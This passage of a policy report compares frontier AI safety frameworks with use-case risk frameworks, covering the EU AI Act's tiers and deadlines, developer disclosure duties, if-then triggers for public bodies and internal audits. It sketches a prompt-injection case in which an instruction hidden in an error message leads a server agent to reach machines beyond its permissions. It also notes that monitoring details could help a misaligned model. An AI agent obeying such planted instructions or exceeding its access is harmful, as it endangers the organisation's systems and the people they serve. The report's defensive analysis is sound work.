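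Kwon and Casper's third gap is that regulators can't find out for themselves which in-house models exist or what they can do. Customers and researchers notice problems with a public product, but for an in-house model the state receives a summary it can't independently check. New York's register will list the developers but not their models. California protects employees who report dangers, while the New York law has no equivalent provision.

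This gap has narrowed the most. METR has examined in-house models at four companies, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and six companies have promised to hire auditors this month. California will publish an anonymised yearly report on serious incidents from January 2027, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. However, METR's pilot depended on the companies' consent and assessed only one month, and no audits have yet taken place under the Illinois requirement or the accord. For now, regulators have few ways to check a company's summary.

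### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. How a developer divides its computing power, and where it uses AI in training, could reveal its research plans. Charnock and colleagues add that if one company disclosed a sharp shift towards in-house research, its rivals might speed up too. Details of monitoring could help a thief, a disloyal employee or a misaligned model that came across the document. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a secret report can also leak from a government office or become public under freedom of information laws.

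Another objection is that managers may prefer not to look very hard for weaknesses if their company has to publish every one it finds. A confidential review could therefore be more honest than a public one.

These arguments are much stronger for the details of safeguards than for basic facts. A thief gains little from learning that a company has a more capable model in-house, that staff use it for coding, or what share of the model's changes to training systems a person reviews. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed even though it had no plan to sell it. Both sets of researchers therefore favour two versions of each report, a general one for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted reviewers.

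Anthropic already works roughly this way. It publishes a redacted risk report, notes where it has removed something, and shares the full text with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy. The policy requires an outside review only if the redactions are serious and the report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. Below that threshold, Anthropic could withhold evidence that an outside expert would need without automatically having to show it to anyone outside the company.

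Other industries give inspectors more access without making everything public. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies send detailed trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration. To do the same, AI regulators would need secure offices and staff who understand the models. Without such staff, a state office could keep a company's quarterly summary secret but fail to notice that the summary omitted an important risk.

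## The two kinds of framework side by side

Use-case frameworks and frontier safety frameworks both have tiers, thresholds and controls, but they classify different things and cover different harms. Most of the other differences in the table follow from these two.

| | Use-case frameworks | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What the tiers sort | One use of AI, or in banks a model together with its use | A model, whatever its use |
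| Whose harm counts | Applicants, claimants, customers and the organisation itself | The public, if the harm is severe |
| What moves something up a tier | A legal test (US agencies), a score (Canada), a grid (Australia), how much depends on the model (banks), or an agent's access | Tests and expert judgement of what the model could do, or help someone do |
| Who decides | Usually the unit that wants the tool; in banks, a separate reviewer can challenge the rating | The developer's own staff and executives |
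| Which controls follow | Tests on the real task, human review, appeals, monitoring | Protection of the model's weights, refusals, checks on users, limits on release |
| What outsiders can read | Short inventory entries (US), every answer and point (Canada), almost nothing (banks) | The framework, and reports on some models, sometimes redacted |
| What happens on a breach | A US agency must stop the use; a bank may face criticism from its supervisor | Possible penalties under state or EU law; for a purely voluntary promise, mainly bad publicity |

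Frontier safety frameworks leave out most of the harm that an employer or a benefits office could do with AI. If a faulty model cost 2,000 claimants $5,000 each, the total loss would be $10 million. That is a hundredth of California's financial threshold for a catastrophic risk, but many of the claimants might be unable to pay their rent.

Developers and deployers also guard against different people. A developer worries mainly about what a malicious stranger could do with its model, while a benefits office worries mainly about mistakes by its own well-meaning staff. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same success rate. A developer would be alarmed by a model that breaks into a network in 10% of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. But a model that sorts only 10% of claims correctly is useless to a benefits office, and even 95% may not be good enough, because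 most claimants get one decision.

Some frameworks combine features of both kinds. According to METR, the risk categories in NVIDIA's frontier safety framework depend on a model's intended use and level of autonomy as well as its capabilities. Banks' risk tiers for their own use of models can likewise take into account both a model's purpose and its complexity.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer rates a new model as highly capable of cyberattacks, adds the safeguards its framework requires and releases the model. A government benefits office then uses it to (a) summarise internal meetings, (b) sort benefit claims, and (c) install server updates, as an agent with administrator access.

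| Use | Risk from its purpose | Risk from its access | Does the cyberattack rating matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarise meetings | Low | Low: reads transcripts and writes text | Hardly |
| (b) Sort benefit claims | High | Moderate: reads personal data | Hardly |
| (c) Install server updates | Low to moderate | High: can change or delete almost anything | Yes |

The use tier and the capability tier can change independently. If the office switched to an older model with little hacking ability, the meeting summaries would stay in the bottom use tier and the benefit claims in the top one. If a manager started using the meeting summariser to sort claims, its use would move from the bottom tier to the top, but the developer's rating of the model would stay the same.

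A claimant could hide instructions in an uploaded document, so the office still has to think about security in (b). But if the model can only put claims in order, the worst it can do is put them in the wrong order, and an attacker could cause that even if the model had no hacking ability.

In (c), the rating is directly relevant to the use. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software may be able to reach systems that its permissions don't cover. An organisation that tiers an agent by its access usually assumes that it can't. Suppose the agent has permission to manage 40 of the office's 2,000 machines, and an attacker hides an instruction in an error message that the agent reads. A weak model could damage those 40 machines. A stronger model that could also break into 5% of the other 1,960 would put 138 at risk.

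The agent was already in the top tier because of its administrator access, so a stronger model would change its residual risk but not its tier. Whoever approved the agent should therefore review it again. The office could require approval for each change, separate the managed servers from the rest of the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. It might still prefer the stronger model, which would probably find more of the flaws that need fixing.

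The developer's safeguards may help, since a model trained to refuse attacks might not follow the hidden instruction. But the office shouldn't rely on refusals if it got the model through a programme like Google's for vetted defenders, which removes the usual guardrails.

### The EU AI Act has tiers for uses and for models

The EU AI Act contains both kinds of tier. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act's rules for AI systems depend on the risks the systems pose, and its rules for general-purpose models on the models' capabilities.

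The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for uses of AI. The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring people for credit. Limited-risk uses face mainly transparency requirements, and the remaining uses face almost no requirements.

A use on the Act's high-risk list can still escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the text of the classification rule, this exception covers systems that:

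- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- look for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides for itself whether the exception applies, so, as in the United States, the organisation with the most to gain from the lower tier makes the first decision. The provider must document its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

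Whether (b) is high-risk depends on what "sort" means. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for public benefits. A system that assesses and prioritises claims is high-risk. So is one that flags claims for possible fraud, even if a case handler then investigates, because the flag determines who faces delay and extra scrutiny. A system that only suggests which official should handle a claim is not on the list. One that summarises medical reports is on the list but exempt if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports.

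That last condition has the same weakness as the American hiring guidance, because the lower tier depends on a human review that may lapse. The European Commission exempts a chatbot that tells a case handler facts such as the applicant's age, but classes one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility as high-risk. This distinction could be even harder to maintain, because a case handler could type both kinds of question into the same chatbot. Unless the office can reliably block the legal questions, it would be safer to treat the whole tool as high-risk.

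The server agent in (c) could fall outside the high-risk tier. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, but a benefits office's servers might not count as critical. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the Act to narrow the definition of a safety component. A component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system that only automates routine work doesn't qualify. The use in which the model's hacking ability matters most could therefore carry the fewest duties under the high-risk rules.

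The upper tier for models is general-purpose models with systemic risk. The first test is the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to the online compliance guide *EU AI Act*, developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice adds risk tiers based on capabilities.

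Neither classification determines the other. Article 6 doesn't mention a model's capabilities, so a use does not become high-risk because the model behind it poses systemic risk. Using a model to sort benefit claims also does not move it into the systemic-risk tier.

Supervision can also be split between regulators. Under the European Union's amended rules, the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the system if one company builds both. If the benefits office uses another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model's developer and a national authority supervises the benefits office. Unless the two regulators share information, the national authority could know all about the agent's permissions but not how well its model can hack.

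### When the EU's rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but those for high-risk uses do not. The main dates, as amended in July 2026, are:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
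| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The change delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that on 2 August the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts that do apply.

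One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The Commission also missed the original Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classification, and was still consulting on a draft in June, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) shows.

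In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't change those demands. The delay still seems reasonable for a company that has no finished standard to follow. It is harder on claimants and job applicants, who will have to wait longer for the Act's protections.

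The exemption for older systems may cause more trouble than the delay. A high-risk system already in use before the rules apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore introduce a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the rules for years. Whether the tool stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside it counts as a significant change. It probably should, since the new model may make quite different mistakes.

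### What developers have to tell those who build on their models

The EU Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a right to some information about it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must tell them enough to have "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The minimum list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes:

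- the tasks the model is meant for, and the policy on acceptable use;
- the release date, the licence and how the developer distributes the model;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the formats of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed to build the model into a system;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, where applicable.

This list doesn't include safety test results. The developer must record them, but has to share them only with the AI Office and national authorities, on request. The company that builds the server agent is therefore entitled to know how many parameters the model has, but perhaps not how often the model broke into a simulated network. The company could argue that a good understanding of the model requires that figure, which seems right for an agent with administrator access. The developer might reply that the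 figure is a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects.

The right belongs to companies that build the model into their own systems. An organisation that buys a finished product has to ask the supplier instead. Developers of open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A buyer can also become a provider without meaning to. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a buyer takes on the provider's duties if it repurposes a purchased system for a high-risk use, puts its own brand on the system or substantially modifies it. A company that used a general office assistant to rank job applicants would take on these duties, and would need information it had never asked for as a customer.

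### What a deployer can and can't take from them

Some developers publish more than the EU minimum, as Google did in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. A deployer can use published test results to decide how much access to give an agent. Those results apply only to the version the developer tested, and a deployer that adds new tools may create a more dangerous system than the one tested.

A deployer can avoid relying on a weak control by reading the developer's account of a model's limits. Microsoft's most persistent attacks got past MAI-Thinking-1's safeguards about a quarter of the time, so an organisation that plans to let this model read emails from strangers should limit what it can do after an attack gets through.

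An organisation can treat a new model version or a higher capability rating as a signal to reclassify its uses of that model. To do this, it has to record in its inventory the model and version each use depends on, the developer's rating, and the edition of the framework behind that rating. The edition matters because developers revise their thresholds, so a "High" rating may not mean the same thing next year. If an office had 300 uses and only 12 gave the model access to other systems, it could reassess those 12 first when the model's cyberattack rating rose.

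But an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the model itself hasn't changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its predecessor's formal status for cyberattack despite being better at it. A new version might also keep the same ratings for weapons and cyberattack but get worse at summarising medical reports. The office therefore needs to repeat its own tests with each new version, whatever the developer's rating. It would also be wise for the contract to require notice of any change in the model or its rating.

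A developer can't provide assurance about the deployer's own data. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of documents in the developer's tests, and the office finds the same 2% across 10,000 claims. That could still conceal a serious problem:

| Claims | Number | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With domestic documents | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| With foreign documents | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

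The office could discover this only by testing on its own claims and dividing the results by group.

A developer also cannot know how the deployer's staff behave, such as whether case handlers still read the documents behind the summaries. It doesn't know who the affected people are, whether a wrong decision would mean a week's delay or the loss of their home, or whether they would know how to appeal. A low rating for dangerous capabilities means only that the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, so it doesn't prove that a supplier's hiring tool is safe.

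### "If-then" triggers for public bodies

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, April 2026) proposes that ministries, courts and other public bodies borrow a practice from AI developers by deciding in advance what to do if a model gains certain abilities, or if particular kinds of incident or misuse appear. A public body might restrict access, order an independent review, add human oversight or suspend the use. Xavier would also have each body sort its uses by type of risk, sector and how easily someone can reverse an error.

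The idea suits the server agent. The office could write a rule that if the developer reports a higher cyberattack rating, the agent loses its administrator access until the security team has tested the new version. Most use-case frameworks call for a new assessment once a year or when the owner reports a change, and the owner may not know that the model has become better at hacking. It is also easier to agree on a suspension before anyone depends on the tool.

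Such a rule works only if the office finds out when the condition is met. It can't test hacking ability itself, so the developer or a government testing institute has to tell it promptly. Xavier wants public institutions to monitor capabilities, but a small agency would struggle to do this well. One central team could monitor them for the whole government and tell each agency which of its uses to check.

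The condition also has to be precise, but Xavier doesn't supply any numbers, and they are harder to choose than they look. Suppose the office checks 200 sorted claims a month, expects an error rate of 3%, and suspends the system if it finds ten or more errors. If the true rate stays at 3%, chance alone will produce ten or more errors in about 8% of months, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the office will miss the change in about 23% of months. Under a better rule, ten errors would trigger a larger sample, and a second bad result would trigger the suspension.

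Someone also has to be able and willing to carry out the suspension. Xavier writes that the controls should "activate automatically", but if the office no longer has enough staff to sort claims by hand, suspending the system could leave people without money. When US agencies faced a rule of this kind in April 2026, several posted no update on their high-impact uses, and a few changed the labels instead. An agency would need a tested fallback, and someone other than the tool's owner should have the power to suspend the use or change the trigger.

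Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal and reports limited evidence on how well the developers' frameworks work in practice. Public bodies would therefore be copying a practice that has not yet been shown to work well for the developers themselves. Trying the proposal on agents with wide access would take little effort, because an agency could start with a handful of uses and record how often each trigger fired and whether anyone acted on it.

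### Internal audit for frontier developers

The other proposal would have developers adopt a practice from banks and other large organisations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, like a bank's third line of defence.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels:

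| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and refusals hold up | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and protection of the weights | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release or override a safeguard, and how staff report concerns | Slowly | Low |

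System-level audits look like the best place to start. Developers already have outsiders test their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks company-wide controls or whether a developer follows its own framework. System-level audits can also use ordinary IT and security auditors, who are easier to hire than experts in dangerous capabilities.

Such an audit could catch failures like Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' chats. An auditor would list every route people use to reach the models, then check whether the filters run on each one. With a check every three months, the eleven-month gap would have lasted at most three months. At the same daily rate, it would have affected at most about 36 million chats instead of 133 million. This assumes the auditors knew about the contractors' route, which the people who set up the filters may have overlooked.

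The timing of audits has to suit the developer's pace of releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. They suggest different frequencies for different subjects. A developer might review governance once a year and safeguards every quarter, and add a quick review before an unusually risky release.

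Auditors also need to see sensitive material, such as test results, code and logs, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, and giving each auditor access only to what the task requires. This would limit the risk, but the developer mustn't be able to use security as an excuse to keep auditors away from its weakest controls.

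Auditor independence may be the hardest condition to meet. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's earlier warning that auditors could struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. If the chief executive dominates the board, an auditor who reports to the board in practice reports to the person who wants the release. The board should at least decide the head of audit's appointment, pay and dismissal without the executives.

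The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers that sign it to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) contains a detailed checklist for assigning them. But signatories can choose who provides the assurance and how, so a weak audit team might satisfy the Code's wording.

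Someone outside the company also needs to learn what the auditors find. A bank's board knows that its supervisor may ask why it ignored an audit finding, but a developer's board could read that a safeguard had failed, approve the release anyway and tell no one. The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking for the audit reports. The outside auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could also check whether the company fixed the problems its own auditors had found.
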